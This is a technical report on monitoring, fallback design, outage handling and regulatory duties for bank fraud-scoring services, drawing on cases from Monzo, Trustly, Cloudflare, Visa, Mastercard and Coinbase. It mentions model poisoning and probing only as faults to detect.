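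A bank can use investigators' verdicts on a sample of alerts to decide whether to raise its threshold. If the example bank's alerts doubled and all the extra ones were false, about 12 in 100 would be real frauds, instead of the usual 23. Twelve investigators could review 100 randomly chosen alerts in just over an hour.

### Which measurement reveals which fault

No single measurement is enough to detect every fault.

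| Fault | Measurement that should reveal it | Measurement that could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late scores | Share of payments with no score in time | Spread of the scores that arrived |
| Constant scores | Share of payments with the most common score | Number of software errors |
| Feature gaps | Share of empty or zero values, and age of the newest data | Total alerts |
| Probing bursts | Attempts and refusals per card, device and merchant | Refusals across the whole bank |
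| Slow poisoning | Recall on a trusted test set, and disagreements with an older model | Change in scores since yesterday |
| Payments that bypass scoring | Comparison of payments made with payments scored | Any figure calculated from scores |

Totals can hide a change in which customers have their payments refused. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated a fraud model that, after retraining, started using customers' membership of a group unrelated to fraud. The share of payments refused stayed at 12.5%, and losses per payment barely changed. The bank would need to count refusals separately for each group to find such a fault. Separate counts could also reveal poisoning that protects one merchant or set of accounts.

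Measures that depend on labels are slower. *ChequeMark* proposes an alarm when a 30-day average of performance falls by more than 5%. If performance suddenly dropped by 20%, the average would take about eight days to fall that far, on top of the wait for labels. Recall calculated too early will look too high, because customers have not yet reported some of the missed frauds. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for sales forecasting, avoids this kind of error by measuring accuracy only once the results are complete, and relies on checks of the incoming data until then.

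One failure can set off many alarms at once. If the payment-history store stopped, dozens of features might go blank and the number of fraud alerts might drop within the same minute. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and industry practice, discusses merging alarms that have the same cause. Engineers can find the broken store faster from one message listing all the affected features than from fifty separate messages.

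### Synthetic test payments

A synthetic test payment is an invented payment that the bank sends through the live service to check the result. Each minute, the bank might send one that should score above 0.90 and one that should score below 0.10. If the service started scoring every payment zero, staff would find out within about a minute, even at night when there are few real payments. The test payments would also reveal missing or late scores. After each release, the bank would have to check that the expected ranges still apply.

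Test payments must not move money or reach the investigators. One high-risk test a minute would produce 1,440 alerts a day, more than twice the team's spare capacity. If the bank also used the tests for training, the model would learn from more invented frauds than real ones. But if a label exempts tests from review, an accomplice inside the bank could attach it to a fraudulent payment. It is safer to limit the exemption to a fixed list of accounts that cannot hold or receive money.

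A test checks only the route it follows, so a test from an established account would not have exposed Metro Bank's date error, which affected accounts opened and used on the same day.

### Comparing payments made with payments scored

Reconciliation can find payments that lack a score, whichever route they took. Each day, the bank takes the list of payments from its accounts system and removes those with a matching score or a recorded reason for having none. If the example bank made 1,000,000 payments, scored 999,400 and recorded that 400 went through unscored during a brief outage, staff would have 200 left to explain.

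The bank should match identifiers instead of just comparing totals. If 200 payments bypassed the service and retries caused it to score 200 others twice, the totals would still agree. Staff should also group the unexplained payments by account type, age and channel. According to The Stack, the date error at Metro Bank affected about 166,000 accounts, an average of about 280 missed transactions per account. A breakdown by account would therefore have shown a clear pattern.

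A transaction can reach a monitoring system and still miss some of its checks. The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025) reports that the cryptocurrency company failed to properly monitor more than 30 million transactions for money laundering over 12 months, about 31% of its total for the period. Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025) reports that the company blamed three coding errors that caused five of its 21 checks to miss some transactions.

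The other 16 checks presumably kept working, so a count of transactions entering the system might have looked normal. A separate count for each check would have been more likely to expose the errors. Coinbase said it fixed the code within three weeks of finding the errors, but the company took almost three years to finish monitoring the affected transactions. That work led to 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions.

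### What to leave out of the log

Detailed logs help staff to investigate, but they also hold private customer information. In 2019, the British bank Monzo found that it had copied customers' card PINs into log files that about 100 engineers could read. Infosecurity Magazine's *Monzo Stored Customer PINs in Log Files* explains that the engineers had access even though Monzo had encrypted the files. The Register (2019) reports that 480,000 customers, a fifth of the total, had to change their PINs at a cash machine. A bank can prevent this kind of mistake by logging only the fields on an approved list.

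Monzo deleted the PINs over a weekend. Deleting an entry from a hash chain would break the chain. A bank can avoid this by keeping personal details elsewhere and putting only their hashes in the log. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording AI agents' actions, does this with sensitive values. The bank can then delete the details later without changing the log. However, a plain hash of a short value is easy to reverse. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, so an intruder could hash them all and look for a match. The bank should add a long random value to the details before hashing them, and delete that value when it deletes the details.

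An intruder who obtained the log could use it to train an accurate copy of the model. A single day's records would provide the feature values, scores and outcomes of a million payments, compared with the 600 approvals and refusals available from 200 stolen cards. Storing feature values and scores separately, under different keys and staff accounts, makes copying the model harder. Engineers usually need only counts to check whether the service is working.

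Storage is a smaller concern. At 2 KB per record, the example bank would add 2 GB a day, or 730 GB a year. To save space, it could keep full details of every payment until most customers have had time to complain, then delete the feature values of undisputed payments, unless financial rules require the bank to keep them longer. This is better than keeping full details only for alerts and a random 1% of other payments, which would cover only about three of the 300 frauds the bank misses each day.

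### When logging slows the service

If the scoring service waits for each log entry to reach a disk before it answers, a disk fault can make scores late even while the model is working. At a bank with a 200-millisecond limit, a two-second disk stall would make every score in that time late.

The hashing itself is unlikely to cause such a delay. On a single processor core in 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second, about 150 times the example bank's average rate. Creating digital signatures took most of the processing, and moving that work to other machines raised the rate to 10,500 entries a second. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) reports that its logger, which records operating-system activity, remains practical under heavy loads.

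A safer arrangement is to put entries in a queue in memory and let a separate program write them to disk. A queue of 100,000 entries would take about 200 MB and hold 2.4 hours of the example bank's payments at the average rate. But a crash would erase whatever was still in the queue. The bank can reduce the loss by also sending each entry to a second machine, without waiting for a reply.

If the queue fills up, the service should drop feature values first and keep the identifier, score and outcome for as long as possible. If it has to drop whole entries, it should count them and record the number once logging resumes, so that reconciliation can account for the gap. If the bank stopped payments until the log recovered, anyone who could fill the disk could shut payments down. But continuing without a log gives an intruder a chance to act unrecorded, so engineers need an alarm well before the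 queue is full. Until logging works again, the bank should also block all changes to models, thresholds and rules except restoring the last working version, and it should record the engineer's action on a separate system.

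## Keeping payments moving when scoring fails

Alarms can alert staff to a scoring fault within a minute, but the payment software has to decide on the next payment within a fraction of a second. The bank must therefore choose in advance what the software will do when it cannot get a normal score. The software can fall back on an earlier version of the service, a simpler model or a fixed rule, and it can treat a €12 lunch payment differently from a €4,000 transfer.

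### Open, closed or stale

Failing stale, which means continuing with the last version known to work, is usually the best first choice because the bank keeps scoring payments. It works well for models, thresholds and rules because they change slowly, and last week's fraud model should still recognise most fraud. It works less well for features, since an hour-old count of a card's payments leaves out everything a thief has bought since. It does not work for scores, because every payment needs its own.

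Cloudflare adopted this order after its November 2025 outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) explains that the company's bot-detection software now rejects a new configuration file that it cannot read and keeps using the old one. If the old file is unavailable, the software fails open and lets web traffic through. For other products, Cloudflare's teams chose to fail open or closed case by case, depending on whether a reduced service was better than none.

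Failing stale does not help if a new file loads correctly but produces bad scores. Releasing the file gradually can catch some of these faults. Cloudflare used to send configuration changes to its whole network within seconds, and another such change in December 2025 cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. It now releases most changes in stages, while software monitors the results and reverses any change that causes trouble. Cloudflare says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

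A bank that fails open can lose the full amount of a payment, whereas Cloudflare's customers get some unwanted bot traffic when Cloudflare fails open. A bank therefore has more reason to decide payment by payment whether to fail open.

### When to hold an unscored payment

Suppose a payment of amount A has a probability p of being fraudulent, and holding a genuine payment costs the bank c in phone calls and lost business. If the bank passes the payment, its expected loss is p × A. If it holds the payment, its expected cost is (1 − p) × c. The bank should therefore hold the payment if:

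p × A > (1 − p) × c

Dividing both sides by p gives a cut-off for the amount:

A > c × (1 − p) ÷ p

With c at €5, the cut-off depends on the fraud rate as follows.

| Probability of fraud | Hold payments above |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | €49,995 |
| 0.1% | €4,995 |
| 1% | €495 |
| 5% | €95 |

At the example bank, 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, so at the start of an outage it would hold only payments above €4,995. Monzo's *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform* gives a rate of one fraud in 10,000 transactions. At that rate and the same cost, hardly any payment would be worth holding.

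The example bank has to lower the cut-off once fraudsters notice the outage. If they made ten times as many attempts, about 420 of the bank's roughly 42,000 payments an hour would be fraudulent. At that fraud rate of about 1%, the cut-off should be €495. Without scores, the bank cannot easily measure this rise, and customers' complaints arrive too late. It could watch for a surge in transfers to new recipients, or lower the cut-off automatically after the first 15 minutes. Fraudsters might also keep each payment just below the cut-off, so the bank needs to limit the total each account can send during the outage.

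Even without a model, the software can use different fraud probabilities for different kinds of payment. If p were 1% for a transfer to a new recipient and 0.01% for a regular one, the bank would hold a €600 transfer to a new recipient but let a regular €4,000 rent payment through. A fallback model estimates a separate probability for each payment.

The formula assumes that a hold stops every fraud. If analysts refused only 55% of the frauds they reviewed, as *PixSim* assumes for scams, the benefit of a hold would fall to 0.55 × p × A, and the cut-off at a 0.1% fraud rate would rise from €4,995 to about €9,080. The cost of a hold also varies. A refused card can leave a customer stranded, and if that cost €20 instead of €5, the original cut-off would rise to €19,980. A should also include any loss the customer bears, or the bank will let too many payments through.

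### Timeouts and retries

A timeout is the longest the payment software will wait for a fraud score. If it is too short, the software stops waiting for scores that were about to arrive, and if it is too long, there is no time left to try anything else.

*Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trade-off between retrying a model and leaving time for a fallback. In its example, the software has 300 milliseconds to get a score, and each call to the model times out after 100. If three calls time out, no time is left for a fallback model. The software could instead stop after two attempts and use the last 100 milliseconds for the fallback, or call the fallback in parallel with the main model and use the fallback's score only if the main model returns none.

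Parallel calls create a lot of extra work to help a few payments. Polleti and colleagues, who work at the payment company Trustly, suggest reserving them for high-value payments. If the example bank made parallel calls only for its largest 5% of payments, it would add 50,000 calls a day instead of 1,000,000.

Retries work well against brief, random delays. If 2% of calls timed out independently, only about eight of the example bank's million daily payments would time out three times in a row. When a service is overloaded, however, a payment's attempts tend to fail together, and making three of them triples the traffic. Trustly sees surges on American football weekends, when customers of gaming companies make many more payments. Its software therefore bases each retry decision on the payment's details, the chance of another failure and the extra delay. The researchers did not test different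 retry rules, but they recommend simulations to compare them.

### Circuit breakers and load shedding

A circuit breaker is software that stops sending requests to a failing service. The example bank might set one to open when half of the last 100 calls have failed, which would take about nine seconds at its average rate. For the next 30 seconds, payments would go straight to the fallback model without waiting for a timeout. This pause would also give an overloaded service time to recover. The breaker would then let a few calls through and resume normal service if they succeeded.

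An ordinary circuit breaker counts errors and timeouts, so it would not open if a model promptly gave every payment the same score. The bank could also set the breaker to open when too many scores match, for example if 90% of the last 1,000 were identical.

Load shedding means refusing some requests immediately so that the service can answer the rest in time. Suppose a service can score 100 payments a second but receives 150. If it takes them in order, the queue grows by 50 a second, and after 0.6 seconds a new request waits 300 milliseconds. From then on, nearly every score arrives too late, even though the service is working at full speed. If the service immediately refuses 50 requests a second, the other 100 get their scores in time and the 50 go to the fallback. Refusing the smallest payments first makes sense because they put the least money at risk.

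Monzo limits how often its fraud software can take each action, such as opening an investigation. Beyond that limit, the software stops taking the action and notifies an engineer. At the example bank, a limit of 300 alerts an hour would prevent a model stuck on high scores from sending 41,700 alerts to investigators. But a fraudster who provoked 300 false alerts could then send payments without raising any more. A safer design would apply the hold formula to payments beyond the limit.

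### Trustly's fallback models

Trustly lets people pay merchants directly from their bank accounts, and it uses data from those banks to assess fraud. It connects to more than 99% of financial institutions in the United States, any of which can be slow or unavailable. When one fails, Trustly may lose a group of fraud-scoring features at once.

For each important group of features, Trustly trains a version of its model without them and switches to it when that group is missing. If the model service is slow or briefly unavailable, the software may retry or use another model. If every model service is down, it uses a small model that is built into the main payment application and needs fewer features and less memory. Polleti (2025), in *Securing Pay by Bank*, points out that this model is available whenever the application is running.

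The alternative to using a fallback model is to give the main model incomplete data. Polleti and colleagues argue that the main model's performance would then be hard to predict, whereas a firm can measure a fallback model's performance before any failure. To switch to the fallback, however, the software has to detect that features are missing. Monzo's feature loader returns the features it could load in time and an error for each one that failed. But a payment count stuck at zero would cause no error, so the software would keep using the main model.

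The weakest of the models trained without a feature group scored 9.09% lower than the main model on a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall, and the built-in model scored 58.06% lower. Polleti and colleagues do not publish the underlying scores or the recall at a working threshold, so readers cannot work out how many frauds each model would miss.

Less than 0.00001% of Trustly's volume reaches the built-in model, which at the example bank would be less than one payment every ten days. An hour without any model service would send it 41,700 payments, more than a thousand years' worth at that rate. Trustly therefore probably had no long outage of this kind during the period it measured, and so had little experience of the built-in model under real conditions.

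A firm with N feature groups might need up to 2^N − 2 fallback models. Each group is either present or missing, which gives 2^N combinations, but the main model covers the case where every group is present, and no model can work when every group is missing. The paper overstates the maximum as N! (N factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N). Both formulas give six for the three groups in the paper's example.

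| Feature groups | Correct maximum (2^N − 2) | Paper's formula (N!) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 3,628,800 |

Even the correct number of models soon becomes too large to maintain. Polleti and colleagues recommend keeping only a few that perform well. If a model that uses only group C does as well as one that uses B and C, the firm should keep the simpler one, because it also works when B is missing.

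Each fallback model also needs its own threshold, since a score of 0.80 may indicate a different level of risk in each model. The example bank could set each threshold to produce no more than 150 alerts an hour, which matches its investigators' capacity of 3,600 a day.

### Stand-in processing by card networks

A card network approves or declines payments for a bank when the bank's authorization system stops responding, but not when only its scoring service fails, so the bank also needs its own fallback.

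Mastercard requires issuers to use stand-in processing and sets minimum values for their spending limits, so an issuer cannot make stand-in processing decline every transaction by setting the limits to zero.

| Check | What it can stop |
|---|---|
| Security code on the magnetic stripe | Some counterfeit cards |
| Changing code from a contactless card in magnetic-stripe mode | Reuse of a copied code |
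| One-time code from the card's chip | Counterfeit chip cards |
| Proof that an enrolled customer authenticated online | False claims of authentication |
| PIN, if the issuer chooses | Thieves who do not know the PIN |
| Daily limits | Further spending after the limit |

None of these checks compares a purchase with the cardholder's habits, so a thief who taps a stolen contactless card could pass them until spending reaches the limit. If Mastercard detects fraud on a range of card numbers, it may refuse some or all stand-in requests for that range, including those from honest customers.

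Issuers can buy more detailed checks. Mastercard offers AI decisions based on more than 200 variables, separate spending limits for each card, and settings prepared in advance for maintenance or cyberattacks, but its description gives no results for these. Card processors also offer stand-in services. Paymentology's *Stand-in Processing* describes a basic version that refuses every payment when the issuer doesn't answer in time, and an enhanced version that can approve payments that meet the issuer's criteria. These criteria typically include limits on the amount, frequency and type of spending. According to Paymentology's *STIP rules*, they often differ from the issuer's normal criteria because the risk is higher.

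Simple stand-in rules can refuse many genuine payments. Visa's *Smarter STIP* reports that issuers approved 93% of payments on average, while stand-in approved 67%. During an eight-hour outage at a Canadian processor in February 2019, stand-in refused all 600,000 payments. In October 2020, Visa therefore introduced a neural network that predicts whether the issuer would have approved each payment.

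Visa states that this is not a fraud model. Most refusals are for reasons such as activity limits or too little money in the account, and the model learns to imitate those decisions along with the few that concern fraud. It matches issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time, but a program that approved everything would match an issuer with a 93% approval rate 93% of the time. The match rate is also a very weak measure of how well the model handles fraud, because at the example bank's fraud rate, wrongly approving every fraud would lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

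During one European bank's outage, the new system raised approval rates by more than 30% for purchases without the card present and by 20% for in-person purchases. Visa doesn't report fraud losses for that outage, so some of the extra approvals may have been fraudulent.

### Monzo's backup bank

Monzo built its own backup, which also covers bank transfers. *How Monzo tolerates full cloud outages* (Lawson and Chatfield, 2025) cites a parliamentary committee's finding that IT failures caused 803 hours of downtime at nine major British banks over two years. That averages about 45 hours a year per bank.

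The backup, called Monzo Stand-in, runs separate software on a different cloud provider. It has 18 services, compared with more than 3,000 in the main system, and adds about 1% to running costs. Monzo wrote new software because an identical copy could fail for the same reason as the original. Lawson and Chatfield cite Britain's air traffic control failure in August 2023, when the same flight plan disabled both the main system and its backup. For the same reason, a fallback fraud model is safer if it has its own feature file and preprocessing code.

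To approve a payment, the backup takes the last balance copied from the main system and subtracts any payments it has since approved. A customer with £150 who spends £100 therefore cannot spend another £100. According to Monzo, the backup also runs several checks in parallel, such as whether the card is frozen and whether the account is open. It refuses all gambling payments, but Lawson and Chatfield describe this as a way to save work, not as protection against fraud.

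Monzo's descriptions of the backup do not mention a fraud model. This is only weak evidence that the backup lacks one, since Monzo might leave it out to avoid helping fraudsters.

Monzo's engineers can switch on all or part of the backup, for all customers or a selected group. They first used all of it for everyone in August 2024, during an outage of about an hour. Bank Automation News (2024) quotes an unnamed source as saying the backup could process 99.9% of payments. Monzo used it again briefly on 19 August 2026. Adams reports in *Why is Monzo down?* that some customers complained of refused cards that day, but the complaints do not establish whether the backup had refused the cards.

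After an outage, the main system applies the backup's decisions without reconsidering them, even if a payment takes a customer into an unapproved overdraft. A bank with this design can still score those payments later to find fraud, but it has to recover the money by other means.

### Handling alerts during an outage

Without scores, investigators need another way to choose which payments to review. If every payment has the same probability of fraud, ranking by amount is the same as ranking by expected loss, which is the probability of fraud times the amount. If the bank has separate probabilities for new and regular recipients, it should use them to calculate expected loss. A €600 transfer to a new recipient with a 1% chance of fraud has an expected loss of €6, while a €4,000 rent payment to a regular recipient with a 0.01% chance has an expected loss of €0.40. The bank should also add up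 payments from the same account or to the same recipient, because a fraudster can split one large theft into many small payments.

Investigators may not be able to review every held payment. If 2% of the example bank's payments scored above the cut-off, it would hold 834 an hour, but with all 45 investigators working it can close only about 450 cases an hour. As the queue grows, honest customers wait longer and each hold does more harm, which is a reason to raise the cut-off.

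Temporary holds can reduce manual review. If the scoring service recovered after ten minutes, software could score the held payments and release most of them without anyone reviewing them. This works for ordinary transfers and Brazil's Pix, but the bank can't hold European instant transfers or purchases at a till, so it has to approve them, refuse them or ask for extra authentication.

Every hold needs an expiry time and a decision that applies if nobody has reviewed the payment by then. The bank could release payments below a higher cut-off and refuse the rest. Investigators should start with large payments that are close to expiry, since they can review the others later.

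Customers who retry a card payment may get two approvals, each reserving money in their account. Mastercard generally requires issuers to release the reserved money within seven days of a final authorization, or 30 days of a preauthorization such as a hotel deposit. A bank that looks for duplicates after an outage can release the money much sooner.

### Rescoring missed payments

When the service recovers, sending all traffic back at once could overload it again, so Monzo's engineers switch off the backup by hand and can move customers back gradually. Before scoring resumes, the bank should add payments made during the outage to its history so that payment counts and similar features are complete.

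The bank can then score the payments it left unscored, at a lower priority than live ones. At ten a second, the 41,700 payments from a one-hour outage would take about 70 minutes. The table shows how many alerts the example bank could expect at its usual alert rate, and how long investigators would need to review them using only their 600 spare reviews a day.

| Length of outage | Payments to score | Expected alerts | Time to review |
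|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 41,700 | 125 | Less than a day |
| 8 hours | 333,000 | 1,000 | Nearly 2 days |
| 24 hours | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 5 days |

If fraudsters had exploited the outage, the numbers would be higher. The bank can avoid overwhelming its investigators by adding no more than 600 of these alerts to the queue each day. It should start with cards and accounts that are still active, where a quick review can prevent further theft, and combine all the alerts about one card into a single case. Payments made since the outage can also help rule out false alarms, as Nguyen and colleagues found for ordinary alerts.

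### Marking fallback decisions before retraining

The decision log should record which model scored each payment and which payments a card network decided in the issuer's place. Fiserv's *Stand-in Details*, a page of the payment processor's technical documentation, lists codes that identify these stand-in decisions. Visa's codes distinguish a response from the issuer, a stand-in response after a timeout, and a stand-in response because the issuer was unavailable. Mastercard's codes distinguish stand-in from its further fallback, X-Code.

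Without these marks, the next model might learn to treat large payments as fraudulent because the bank refused them during an outage. The bank should therefore leave refused payments out of the training data unless someone has investigated them. Payments that passed can go into training after the usual wait for complaints. The bank should also measure the fallback's recall separately, to avoid mistaking a weak fallback for a decline in the main model.

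A bank that fails open can check its usual refusals by scoring the payments after the outage. Complaints then show how many of the payments it would have refused were fraudulent. The result may not apply to ordinary days if fraudsters took advantage of the outage.

### Testing the plan

A bank can test its hold rule by removing the scores from a past day's payments and calculating the losses at different cut-offs. Monzo writes its fraud rules so that the output depends only on the inputs, which lets it test them on past data before release. Past data cannot show how fraudsters would react to an outage, so the bank should repeat the test with five or ten times as much fraud.

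Lawson and Chatfield describe three tests that Monzo runs on its live system. In shadow testing, the main system and the backup both decide on the same payments, and software compares their decisions, but the backup's don't take effect. Engineers expect some differences and investigate if they increase. Monzo also tests the backup's connection to Mastercard, and it lets the backup serve a small number of real customers, about 500 a day out of 15 million according to AWS's *Boosting resilience using a multicloud strategy with Monzo*. This last test is good evidence that the backup works, but not that it could serve all customers at once, which the August 2024 outage tested better.

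Shadow testing would also suit a fallback fraud model. If it scored a sample of payments every day, the bank would know the model's current recall and precision before having to rely on it. Neither Monzo's accounts of its backup nor Visa's description of stand-in gives recall or precision for fraud detection.

The bank also needs to cause faults deliberately, on a small share of payments and with a cap on the money at risk. Engineers can remove one feature group, delay the scoring service by a second or make it return a constant score, then check that the right fallback takes over. Delaying the service is a harder test than shutting it down, because calls to a stopped server often fail immediately, while calls to a slow one use up the time limit.

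Staff also have to practise. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could lock engineers out of the tools they need to fix it. It created backup ways to log in to 18 important services, and on 7 April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 staff. A bank's drill should include using its emergency accounts and returning to normal scoring, because a mistake during the return could start a second outage.

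## What financial rules require of these services

Few financial rules mention fraud scoring by name. Most apply to a scoring service because it is a computer system that payments depend on, a statistical model, or a system that handles card numbers. European Union law requires banks to test switching to their backup systems every year, whereas American guidance on models does not mention backups.

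### Operational resilience in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, has applied to banks and payment firms since January 2025. Its strictest requirements cover systems that support a "critical or important" function. If a bank cannot safely make payments without fraud scores, its scoring service likely supports such a function.

DORA requires a bank to record, test, approve and verify every change to its systems, to limit access to what each task needs, and to use strong authentication. The bank must have enough capacity for peak volumes and look for single points of failure. All but the smallest firms must also keep redundant capacity, and their yearly tests must include cyberattacks and a switch from the main systems to the backup. When a bank activates its recovery plans, it must keep accessible records of what happened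 before and during the disruption.

A retrained model is a change to software, so the approval duty probably covers it. It is less clear whether the rules cover labels. DORA requires banks to protect data from poor administration and human error, which could include mislabelled payments, but its articles on protection do not mention training data or signed model files. They also leave each bank to decide whether its fraud scoring should fail open, closed or stale.

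Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 adds technical detail, requiring banks to protect their logs against tampering and deletion, synchronise their clocks, and renew certificates before they expire. These duties address several faults that could stop a scoring service or hide an intruder's actions.

Under DORA, banks must also test the systems behind critical functions every year. Some firms, chosen by supervisors, must undergo a tougher test at least every three years, in which specialists imitate real attackers on live systems. The testers could try to probe or poison a fraud model, but DORA does not require them to.

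### Reporting a failure

The Bundesbank's *Digital operational resilience Act (DORA)* lists the separate standards that define a major incident and set the reporting deadlines. An incident in a critical service generally counts as major if it passes two of several thresholds. These include more than two hours of downtime, an incident length of more than 24 hours, costs above €100,000, and an effect on more than 10% of usual daily transactions. A three-hour scoring outage at the example bank would affect about 125,000 payments, or 12.5% of the daily total, so it would probably count as major.

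The bank would then have to notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It would have to send an intermediate report within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. According to the text of DORA reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the final report is due once the bank knows the root cause and the actual impact, even if it has not yet fixed the fault.

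A less noticeable fault could also qualify. If a broken feature made the example bank miss 200 more frauds a day, at an average loss of €500 each, the fault would cost €100,000 a day and would probably pass the thresholds for cost and duration if it lasted more than a day. But the deadlines start only when the bank notices the fault, and Metro Bank took almost three years to find its date error.

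### Fraud checks under current EU payment law

Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which supplements the Payment Services Directive now in force (PSD2), requires payment firms to monitor transactions for fraud. Firms must consider factors including the transaction amount, stolen login details, known fraud methods and signs of malware. They must also keep detailed transaction logs, but they do not have to use machine learning.

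The regulation also lets a firm skip extra authentication for an online payment if real-time analysis shows that the risk is low and the firm's overall fraud rate is within these limits.

| Payment up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of the same type, measured over 90 days. If all the example bank's payments were online card purchases of equal value, and it stopped every fraud it flagged, the 300 daily frauds it missed would give a rate of 0.03%. The bank could then skip authentication for low-risk payments of up to €250.

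A one-day outage in which the bank failed open would raise the 90-day fraud rate only to about 0.031%. A slow loss of quality would raise it more, to 0.07% if poisoning or a broken feature reduced recall to 30%. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, the bank would have to authenticate more payments between €100 and €250.

Each exempt payment also needs its own risk analysis, so a bank with neither a working score nor an adequate fallback cannot use this exemption and must ask the customer to authenticate unless another exemption applies. Firms that use the exemption must have their method, model and reported fraud rates audited every year.

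### The new Payment Services Regulation

A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) would replace much of PSD2, but it was not yet in force in late 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic affairs committee approved it by 45 votes to two. The full Parliament provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026. If the regulation is published between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main fraud-refund rules would start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029.

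The EU's Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will require real-time monitoring of instant transfers, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Vixio's *Revised EU Payments Regulation Package Moves Closer With Release of Draft Texts* reports that firms that fail to monitor transactions correctly will be liable for the resulting fraud losses. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect technical standards on monitoring 12 months after the PSR enters into force. Since most of the PSR applies after 21 months, banks would have about nine months to adapt their systems to the final standards.

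Under the compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the recipient's bank may return a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, and must return it if those reasons are "clear and incontrovertible". For an instant transfer, it must notify the payer's bank within the ten seconds allowed for the payment itself, so software will have to make the decision.

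A high score may not be enough to justify a return, because under the text an unusual payment is not suspicious for that reason alone. A score of 0.93 based on an unusual amount would be weaker grounds than the same score based on several confirmed frauds involving the recipient's account. In a dispute, the recipient's bank has to prove that it did not ignore a clear case of fraud, and a log containing only the score would be of little help in doing so.

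The text excuses firms from liability in abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances that they could not have avoided. A bank would probably struggle to use this defence after an ordinary vendor outage, because DORA requires it to plan for one.

Banks will also have to exchange information about suspected fraud, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). They must assess what they receive before using it in decisions about a customer relationship, which gives some protection against one bank's mistaken fraud marker spreading to others.

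### The AI Act's exception

The EU's AI Act places strict duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except AI used to detect financial fraud. A scoring service used only for fraud is therefore exempt from most of these duties, but the exception would not cover a bank that also used the scores to decide on loans for that second use.

The Act exempts developers of fraud models from duties that address problems these models face. High-risk systems must log events automatically and resist attacks such as data poisoning and inputs designed to fool the model. The Act also mentions backup plans as a way to make high-risk systems robust.

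### United States

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies on 17 April, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. It does not mention signing, logging or fallback models.

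The guidance may cover only part of a scoring service. It covers boosted trees and other statistical models but excludes simple fixed rules and generative AI. For example, it covers a model that gives a payment a score of 0.93, but probably not a fixed rule that exempts a merchant from scoring, although that rule could let through more fraud than an error in the model. It also excludes a language model that investigates alerts. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version issued by the regulator of national banks, mentions plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

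The Federal Reserve recommends that a bank understand the design, development data and performance of a model it buys from a vendor, and keep comparing the model's results with actual outcomes. It accepts that vendors may withhold their code and data. A bank can still measure recall and precision on its own customers' payments.

If a model is urgently needed, such as during a new wave of fraud, the guidance allows a bank to use it before validating it, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. The guidance also recommends considering how several models could fail together because they rely on the same data. This applies to a fallback model that shares the main model's payment-history store.

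A rule that the banking agencies adopted in 2021 requires a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. A service provider must tell its client banks as soon as possible if an incident has disrupted, or is likely to disrupt, their service for four hours or more. A vendor might not consider its service disrupted if its model returned bad scores on time.

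### United Kingdom

Binding rules require British banks to identify their important business services and set their own impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption they could accept before it caused intolerable harm. Since 31 March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

A limit on downtime alone would not cover many scoring failures. If the example bank failed open, payments would continue, but 29 extra frauds an hour would go through. The bank could also limit the number or value of payments it allows without a score. The rules require banks to test their plans but do not require a fallback model or signed files.

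Since October 2024, British payment firms have been able to delay some domestic transfers until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. They need reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. This gives investigators days to contact a possible scam victim, compared with ten seconds for an instant transfer in euros. The power probably does not let a bank delay every transfer during a scoring outage, because a missing score is not evidence of fraud.

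The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, has had guidance on model risk in effect since May 2024. The guidance sets expectations for validating and monitoring models, including those from vendors. It applies to banks approved to use internal models to calculate their capital.

### The card industry's security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to systems that store, process or transmit card numbers, and to systems that could affect their security. Card networks impose it through contracts, although some laws also refer to it. The standard covers a scoring service that receives full card numbers. A service that receives only substitute numbers may avoid many requirements if the firm isolates it properly.

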